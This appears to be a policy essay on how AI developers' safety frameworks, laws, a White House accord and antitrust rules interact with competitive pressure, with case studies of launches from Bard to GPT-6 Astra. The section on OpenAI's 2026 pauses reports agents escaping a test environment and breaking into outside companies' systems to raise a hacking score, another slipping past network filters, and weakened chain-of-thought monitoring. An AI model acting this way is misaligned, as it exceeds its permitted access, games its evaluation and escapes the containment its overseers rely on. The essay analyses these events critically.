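Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability, for example in hacking or biological weapons, needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception that lets it adjust these requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

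Before using the exception, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the level of danger. It must then announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also commits to sharing information that supports its claim to have stronger safeguards. The stated purpose is to avoid a race to the bottom.

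Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. Its main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions. It can't know that its safeguards are stronger than a rival's without knowing how well the rival's safeguards work, and firms publish only part of that information. The duty to announce an adjustment is more useful because it would let outsiders challenge the decision.

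An older OpenAI document, its Charter, commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the Charter does not define which projects qualify or how close they must be. OpenAI could therefore always say that the condition had not been met.

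### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of danger until it had suitable safeguards, even if that meant stopping. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

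Anthropic widened the exception in its safety policy in October 2024. The revision allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. To do so, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI added a clause much like this one six months later.

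In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development even if its rivals did not. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports, to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

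Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that promises by a single firm made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy contains a similar argument: if careful developers pause and others do not, the firms with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models.

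Chris Painter, METR's policy director, found the change understandable but took it as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. Kaplan denied that Anthropic had given in to commercial pressure.

The new condition for a delay may rarely apply. The best model usually keeps its lead for only a few weeks, so Anthropic could meet the condition one month and not the next. If two firms each believe the other is ahead, neither has to wait under this kind of rule.

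### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do little good unless every developer of frontier models adopts them. Whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others do. This is broader than OpenAI's clause, since Google can hold off on these safeguards even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

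Meta's framework of the same month mentions rivals less directly. Meta promised not to release a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes, and to stop developing such a model if Meta could not reduce the danger enough. A model does not uniquely enable an attack that people could already carry out with another firm's model. Every dangerous model a rival releases could therefore make it easier for Meta's next model to meet this standard.

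xAI, now SpaceXAI, used fixed scores in its framework of August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. A number like this does not move when a rival behaves badly, and outsiders can check it more easily than a judgement about overall risk. But xAI chose both the number and the questions, and it can revise either.

### Whether the exceptions make sense

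The main argument for these clauses is that a careful firm that stops alone may only lose customers and influence to a careless one. Many people in the industry believe this. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading firms signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

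The sales data partly support this argument, since Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a firm would lose most of its market share if it released nothing new for a year. But it would lose far less from a month's delay, so the argument is a much better excuse for refusing an indefinite pause than for skipping a few more weeks of testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that lowering safeguards adds little risk once a rival has released something dangerous. Whether this is true depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster within a year, and a second firm's model has a 1 per cent chance with full safeguards and a 5 per cent chance with weaker ones. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 10.9 per cent when the second firm keeps its full safeguards and 14.5 per cent when it weakens them.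 Weakening them adds 3.6 percentage points, only slightly less than the 4 points it would add if the rival's model did not exist.

The argument for relaxing safeguards because a rival's are poor is stronger when both firms' models pose the same danger. A criminal who can already get instructions for an attack from one model gains little from a second. But a model that escapes its developer's control adds a separate danger to those posed by other firms' models, so a rival's poor safeguards are no reason to relax one's own in that case.

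Critics are more worried that one firm's use of its exception can lead other firms to use theirs. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, which limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the least careful firm sets that limit. If three firms' safeguards score 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, the first two could drop to just above 3, and drop again if the third firm cut its own. Firms also cannot see each other's safeguards clearly, so they could lower their own because they mistakenly think a rival is laxer.

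### OpenAI's new rules

In August 2026, OpenAI departed from this pattern by pausing some work and slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, had publicly argued days earlier that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

OpenAI also told Axios that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that firms need enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, expected the length of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure.

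By November, after a second pause, OpenAI had added several rules. Besides its reviews between stages, it now requires safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also no longer gives models live internet access during frontier training. These rules apply well before a model has a launch date, so they may be harder to drop to meet a deadline than a last round of tests.

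Investors are another source of pressure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in late September Sam Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it still needed to impress investors.

### Late and missing system cards

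A promise to publish safety information is easier to check than a promise to be careful. In 2023 Google, OpenAI and other firms told the White House they would publish reports on all significant new models. The best-documented failures to keep that promise date from 2025.

| Model | Launch | Safety documentation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | technical report at launch; safety assessment in September | added during peer review at the journal Nature |
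| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | published as OpenAI widened access to the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | Google called the first release experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | no system card | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depend on labels the firms choose. Anyone could use the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4.1 was more defensible, since the company already had stronger models, but developers could still build products on GPT-4.1. The Decoder noted that one day after launching the model, OpenAI announced a new document, the Safeguards Report, which it planned to publish with each new model.

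A delay of a few weeks in publishing safety results matters because many customers may already have switched to the new model by then. At the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate, about a third of buyers' eventual shift to a new model would happen within the 22 days Google took to publish its model card, and slightly more than half within the six weeks xAI took.

The largest firms appear to have published system cards more promptly in their recent launches. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, the day the model was released. By then, publishing on time was no longer purely voluntary.

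### What the law requires firms to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes their risk assessments and the role of outside testers.

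The law allows a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Few large firms would postpone a launch to avoid that. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, a frontier model selling enough to repay its training costs would bring in $1 million in between three hours and a little over a day. Bad publicity from breaking the law could cost more than the fine.

The law requires firms to follow their own frameworks but sets no minimum standard of testing, so compliance can depend on how a framework is worded. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the rule only for models that can also work alone for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. A firm may change its framework if it publishes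 the change and its reasons within 30 days, so it appears lawful to add an exception that relaxes the firm's own requirements when rivals are careless.

European rules give regulators more information than they give the public. Firms can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on a powerful new model by the time it goes on sale, though it can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The public receives a summary only if it would help people assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the Act itself applies to both. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a far larger penalty than California's.

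In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its approach is still based on the Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Courts and regulators may find those extra practices harder to enforce, and a firm under pressure could drop them most easily.

California's rules may not last. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws with a national standard, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026). An executive order then set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that developers who take part submit a model 30 days before its public release. If every firm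 took part, none would fall behind by waiting, but a firm that skips the review could release its model up to a month sooner.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. It is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

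1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they keep to their developers' aims, both during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

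The Accord creates no legal duties, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast firms develop or release models. Nor does it require firms to publish their audits. The economist Gan (2026) concludes from a mathematical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the Accord will not slow the race, because each firm still gains as much as before from speeding up.

The agreement could still affect safety practice. Outside testers complain that firms decide whether to give them access, and all five AI developers that signed have now accepted in principle that their controls should be checked independently. But an auditor can confirm that a firm's controls work as designed without asking whether the firm allowed enough time to test a particular model. Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer signed, so a signatory can still point to a rival outside the agreement.

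### How competition law limits a joint slowdown

If no firm wants to slow down alone, firms could agree to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, even when the competitors have good intentions.

Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by several firms to delay their models looks much like an agreement to restrict output.

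Felstead applies these tests to coordinated pausing, a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones. Other developers learn of the result and stop similar work too. They resume once they have studied the danger and put suitable precautions in place. The legal risk depends on why the other firms stop:

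- If each firm stops by its own choice, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the firms sign a contract to stop together, courts may well treat it as an illegal restriction of output.
- If each firm separately hires the same auditor and promises to stop when told to, the arrangement still ties one firm's output to another's test results. The auditor's independence would give the firms a better case for the rule of reason.
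- If a law or regulation requires them to stop, obeying it does not break competition law.

A lawsuit may soon test whether informal coordination between AI firms is legal. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. Huamani reports that the subscribers claim the firms made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They do not object to a firm slowing down on its own.

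The plaintiffs must show that the public statements amounted to an agreement. That could be difficult, because courts have held that competitors do not break Section 1 merely by watching each other and acting alike. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept launching models that month. But the threat of a lawsuit may make executives reluctant to discuss release dates with rivals, even when they have a good safety reason.

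Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline gives the administration's view that the firms want to protect themselves from competitors.

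Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The administration also likes the current race. In March 2026, White House economic official Ryan Baasch called it a blessing that every week one firm's model overtakes another's on some benchmark, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

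For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether safety agreements need special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to pass an antitrust exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for rules that limit competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

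Most of the experts thought that guidance from the competition agencies would help, though one stressed that the agencies would have to answer promptly. A firm can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that firms have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic did some of this work in 2025, when each ran its safety tests on the other's public models. Shared tests and warnings about newly found dangers are much easier to defend in court than a joint delay because they do not require rivals to agree on when to release anything.

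## Five launches that rivals hastened or that firms held back

Safety frameworks set out what a firm may do when a rival is less careful, but specific launches give a clearer view of how firms behave under pressure. Five of the best known involve Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each, it helps to ask what a rival had done, whether the launch date moved, what happened to safety testing, what the firm gained or lost, and how strong the evidence of its motive is.

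### Google's Bard, February 2023

Google could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. It unveiled a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the public. After ChatGPT appeared, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that Google's chatbot had similar abilities but might spread false information, so the company had decided to wait.

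ChatGPT's success soon changed that decision. Google's founders, who had given up their executive posts, attended emergency meetings, and managers told staff to speed up work on a competitor. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Microsoft had planned an event for the next day to present a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, and many journalists concluded that Google had hurried to announce Bard first.

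In a demonstration, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 8 per cent on 8 February, reducing its market value by $100 billion. The error may not explain the whole fall. Investors had watched Microsoft's presentation the day before, and they may have been reacting to a threat to Google's search business that existed regardless of Bard's mistake.

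Competition hastened Bard's announcement more than its release. Google had planned to open Bard widely by the end of February, but on 21 March it opened only a waiting list, for users in the United States and Britain. In the meantime, Pichai asked 80,000 employees to spend two to four hours each testing it. If they all did, they tested Bard for 160,000 to 320,000 hours in total, though most of them had no training in finding dangerous answers.

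After more testing, people at Google still disagreed about whether Bard was ready. Employees urged the company's leaders not to launch it, and according to press reports executives overruled a negative risk assessment by Google's AI ethics team. In June 2023, Ireland's data protection authority blocked Bard's launch in the European Union because it wanted an assessment of the effects on privacy, which delayed the launch there by a month.

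Pichai denied that Bard was a knee-jerk reaction and pointed to Google's long history in AI. Google could have worked on the technology for years and still rushed to announce it. The date, the instructions to staff and Google's earlier decision to wait are convincing evidence that a rival changed the company's plans.

The benefit of hurrying is much less clear. Bard averaged about 220 million monthly visitors by the end of the year, so neither its late start nor its bad first week kept Google out of the market. Microsoft also had trouble when its chatbot sent some early users threatening messages, and ten days after the launch event the company limited conversations to five questions.

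### OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text. Google's annual developer conference began the next day.

Two months later the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic dangers to meet a launch date chosen by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team responsible told the newspaper that the tests had taken a single week and were sufficient, but that squeezing them into so little time was not the best way to do them. OpenAI's spokeswoman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied that the company had cut corners.

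In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o, which had been planned for later in 2024, to beat Google, and that this cut months of planned safety testing to a week. Seven more lawsuits with similar claims followed in November 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

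These lawsuits add less evidence than their number suggests. Much of what they allege about testing had already appeared in the press, so they do not independently confirm it. The claim that OpenAI had a later launch date in mind is more specific, and internal documents produced in court could prove or disprove it.

OpenAI gave its own account of the testing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme in which AI developers describe their safety practices. It worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. The testers had access to snapshots of the model at different stages of training for several months before deployment.

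This account and the newspaper's story concern different tests, so both could be true. Outsiders could have explored early snapshots for months while OpenAI's own staff had one week for their formal tests of catastrophic risk. The "several months" needs qualifying, however, because the outsiders had had access for about ten weeks when the text version reached the public, and they were still testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which it published 87 days after the launch, dates their access from early March to late June 2024.

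OpenAI hurried one part of the launch but was more cautious with the model's voice. It demonstrated the new voice feature in May but postponed the first release to users from June to late July, partly to improve how well the model refused certain content. The demonstration had already generated publicity for the feature before users could try it.

The short tests have only a weak connection to the harm described in the lawsuits. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week covered dangers such as help with weapons and hacking. Another month of them would probably have revealed little about how the model behaves over weeks of conversation with a distressed teenager. That would have required different tests, which OpenAI might have had time to think of if it had not been working towards a date in May.

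### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the model took first place on many public rankings. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Improving ChatGPT now came before other work, and the company would postpone projects including advertising, shopping and health tools. Google's managers had reportedly used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier.

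GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. The Verge had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI had planned the release for later in the month but moved it up because of Google. According to the Wall Street Journal, some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, told reporters that the code red had helped by concentrating staff and computing power but was not the reason for launching that week. She said OpenAI had been working on the model for many months.

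Simo was surely right that GPT-5.2 took months of work, so Gemini 3 can have affected only the final weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, whereas 97 days had passed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The short gap could reflect a rushed launch, but Segreto's release dates show similar gaps before many later launches, including some that followed no emergency. If OpenAI moved the date, it was probably by days or a couple of weeks.

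There is no public evidence that OpenAI reduced safety testing for GPT-5.2. It published the system card on launch day and described its safeguards as largely the same as for the previous models. The employees who reportedly wanted more time wanted it to improve the product, a different complaint from the one about GPT-4o.

The code red may also have been an overreaction. On launch day Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than he had feared. By then the company had delayed several products, including the advertising it introduced in early 2026. So a race with a rival can delay some releases while speeding up others, and a count of flagship models would miss the delays.

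### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, April to June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that was well ahead of its rivals in cybersecurity, and decided not to sell it widely. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that on 7 April the company revealed Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before criminals obtained similar tools.

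Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

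No rival forced Anthropic to hasten or delay the release. Anthropic had a working model but kept it from most customers for nine weeks, which gave it time to build safeguards. It had not announced an earlier date for general sale, so outsiders cannot say that it missed one.

Anthropic does not seem to have lost customers by waiting. Its share of spending on Vercel's service was the same in June as in April. This is encouraging for anyone who wants firms to delay releases, but Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout, and customers had no better hacking model to switch to. A firm that waited while a rival sold an equivalent model would be at greater risk of losing customers.

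The restricted preview also made Anthropic more visible. According to Axios, the announcement pushed the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper for new models. Such attention is valuable to a company, so Anthropic could have had commercial as well as safety reasons for holding the model back. A shortage of chips to run a large model could have been another reason. It isn't clear from the public record how much each reason mattered. Still, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of sales of its best model.

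### When early access beats a public release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine Anthropic's choice. It compares how people who defend software fare if a powerful AI model reaches everyone at once, defenders first, or nobody.

Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. The AI firm moves first by choosing W, the number of weeks that only defenders have the new model. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks on average to install. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also study it to learn what it repairs.

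Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, an attacker who knows of a flaw has a 14 per cent chance each week of turning it into a working exploit, compared with 26 per cent with Mythos.

If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average, and the expected length of the race is the sum of these averages. With Mythos, an attacker needs an average of 1/0.31 weeks to find a flaw and 1/0.26 weeks to exploit it, a total of about 7.1 weeks. The other times below are calculated the same way, with a week added for shipping the patch.

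| Who has Mythos | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

A public release speeds up both sides but doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has the new model, the defender finishes first. These averages cover a single flaw and leave out the attacker's option of studying the patch, which the full game includes.

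Landolt and colleagues find the same pattern when they solve the full game. As both sides move together from GPT-4o to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's total losses hardly change. They compare this to the Red Queen's race, in which everyone runs faster and stays in the same place. How well the defender does depends on how its model compares with the attacker's.

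The firm in the game balances the defender's gain against its own cost of waiting:

U(W) = u(W) − cW

Here u(W) is the defender's welfare, which is negative because it consists of losses and costs, and c is the firm's loss from each week of waiting. Both are measured in units of the damage from one week of exploiting a flaw that nobody has patched. With two flaws and c set at 0.05, the best choice is W = 24 weeks. This reduces the defender's losses by 3.48 units compared with a public release, while the firm loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units, so the net gain is 2.28. Early access is also better than keeping the model from everyone, which would leave defenders with the old tools too.

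The finding that early access is the best choice is more reliable than the estimate that it should last 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues could not measure the weekly probabilities, so they asked five versions of GPT-5.1, each given a different expert role, to estimate them from test results. When they varied the estimates at random, early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of trials. But they had no public data on how much a firm loses by waiting, and the best period fell to about 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two.

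Anthropic's nine weeks look short by comparison, but Fable 5 had safeguards, unlike the model released at the end of the period in the game. If those safeguards worked, attackers still lacked the full power of Mythos in June. Some practical evidence suggests that the head start was useful. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used Mythos to find and repair 271 flaws before the public had access, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

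The game leaves out rival AI firms. If a competitor sells an equally capable model in week ten, attackers can use that one and the defenders' advantage ends, whatever the first firm does. Twenty-four weeks is about four times as long as a top model usually leads, by Tunguz's estimate. A lead in hacking may last longer than a lead in general ability, but a rival could still cut short a long period of early access. The firm in the game also counts the defender's losses as its own. A real firm bears only a fraction of them and so would choose a shorter wait, as the authors acknowledge.

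### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI stopped several different activities between July and October 2026, and news reports often called all of them a pause. None of these stoppages halted model sales.

The first followed a security failure. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a better score on a hacking test. Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

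On 7 August OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability and promised more tests and stricter security before any release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading AI firm delaying a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

The best-known pause became public on 18 August, when OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. During the pause, OpenAI looked for weaknesses in its own research systems by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date.

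The last stoppage came in September. On the 20th, an agent that was learning to search the web inside a sealed environment found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. 吴 (2026) reports in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but the company needed two and a half hours to end the task.

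| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From late July | running top models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet | limited code execution, then tasks approved one by one |
| Two weeks before 18 August | reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | smaller training runs and tests |
| In force on 18 August, no end date | the largest planned reinforcement-learning run; many tasks involving Astra | Astra work that met the new security rules |
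| September, until 1 October | training, testing and tool use with the newest models | sales of finished models |

Accounts of the September pause differ on when it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In November, OpenAI said the pause began on 20 September, the day of the escape. OpenAI may have stopped some work that day and the rest five days later.

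### What OpenAI released in the meantime

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning about the model and two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

The slowdown seems to have delayed Astra's release, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government that it planned to postpone the launch. Nobody outside the company knows the original date, so the length of the delay is uncertain, but it probably lasted weeks.

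OpenAI used at least part of that time for safety work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The company also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, which is more than a firm would spend only to look careful.

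InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a worrying result from OpenAI's system card, a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on that reasoning, but it also inspects the model's internal activity and its actions, so it does not fail if the written reasoning is misleading. Still, OpenAI released its most dangerous model to date when one of its main ways of monitoring the model had become less useful.

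On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That was the third day of the September pause according to OpenAI's dates, but Condon dates the start of the pause later. GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September, during the pause by either set of dates.

This isn't necessarily hypocrisy. OpenAI paused work on its newest models because they were escaping from its research systems, and selling a finished model does not add to that risk. But the September pause is poor evidence that a firm can stop and keep its customers, because customers lost nothing at the time. Any customers OpenAI lost because of the pause would leave months later, when the models it had stopped training were late.

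OpenAI says the new security rules were very costly and delayed its research. But they seem to have helped it react faster. In September it needed two and a half hours to end a task, and by November it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI's stated motive for the pauses is plausible because each one followed a specific incident or test result, and its framework required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level. Keeping staff was another reason to slow down. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. If he is right, competition for staff can encourage a firm to be cautious, even though competition for users usually encourages it to release models faster.

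Competition does not seem to have stopped OpenAI from acting alone. OpenAI had helped to word the July statement about competitive pressure, in which more than 1,200 employees of AI firms called for an international way to slow development. Weeks later Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. Anthropic, which had argued in August that it did not need to pause, then stopped some of its own training after similar incidents, Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI's example may have made that easier, though Anthropic also had its own incidents to respond to.

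### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Launch date | Safety testing | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | announced early, released later than planned | executives overruled a negative assessment | strong for the announcement |
| GPT-4o | earlier, according to lawsuits | one week for tests of catastrophic risk | fair: anonymous staff and a partial admission |
| GPT-5.2 | probably earlier by days or weeks | no known reduction | fair: a memo and press reports, which OpenAI disputed in part |
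| Mythos and Fable 5 | general sale held back nine weeks | more time for safeguards | mostly Anthropic's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra | later, by an unknown amount | more tests and monitoring | OpenAI's account, supported by specific incidents |

Pressure from rivals probably brought forward three of these launches or announcements, but only for GPT-4o is there good evidence that testing was also compressed. Even there, the person who described the single week of tests considered them sufficient. Google's managers went ahead with Bard despite the results of an internal review, so the failure was one of judgement, which more time would not have fixed. Earlier launches were therefore linked to weaker safety work in at least one case, but by no means always.

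Both firms that held a model back did so because of its hacking ability. Hacking has identifiable victims, including governments and large companies that are also customers, and testers can demonstrate the danger by breaking into a system. A firm may find it harder to justify a delay over a danger it cannot demonstrate as clearly, such as a chatbot's effect on lonely people.

Mythos is the best evidence that a firm can delay a release and keep its customers. Astra is weaker evidence because no published sales figures isolate the effect of its delay. LaMDA is evidence against this. Google held it back out of what its leaders described as caution, and OpenAI took the public's attention with ChatGPT. Google recovered because it had money and users that a smaller firm would have lacked.

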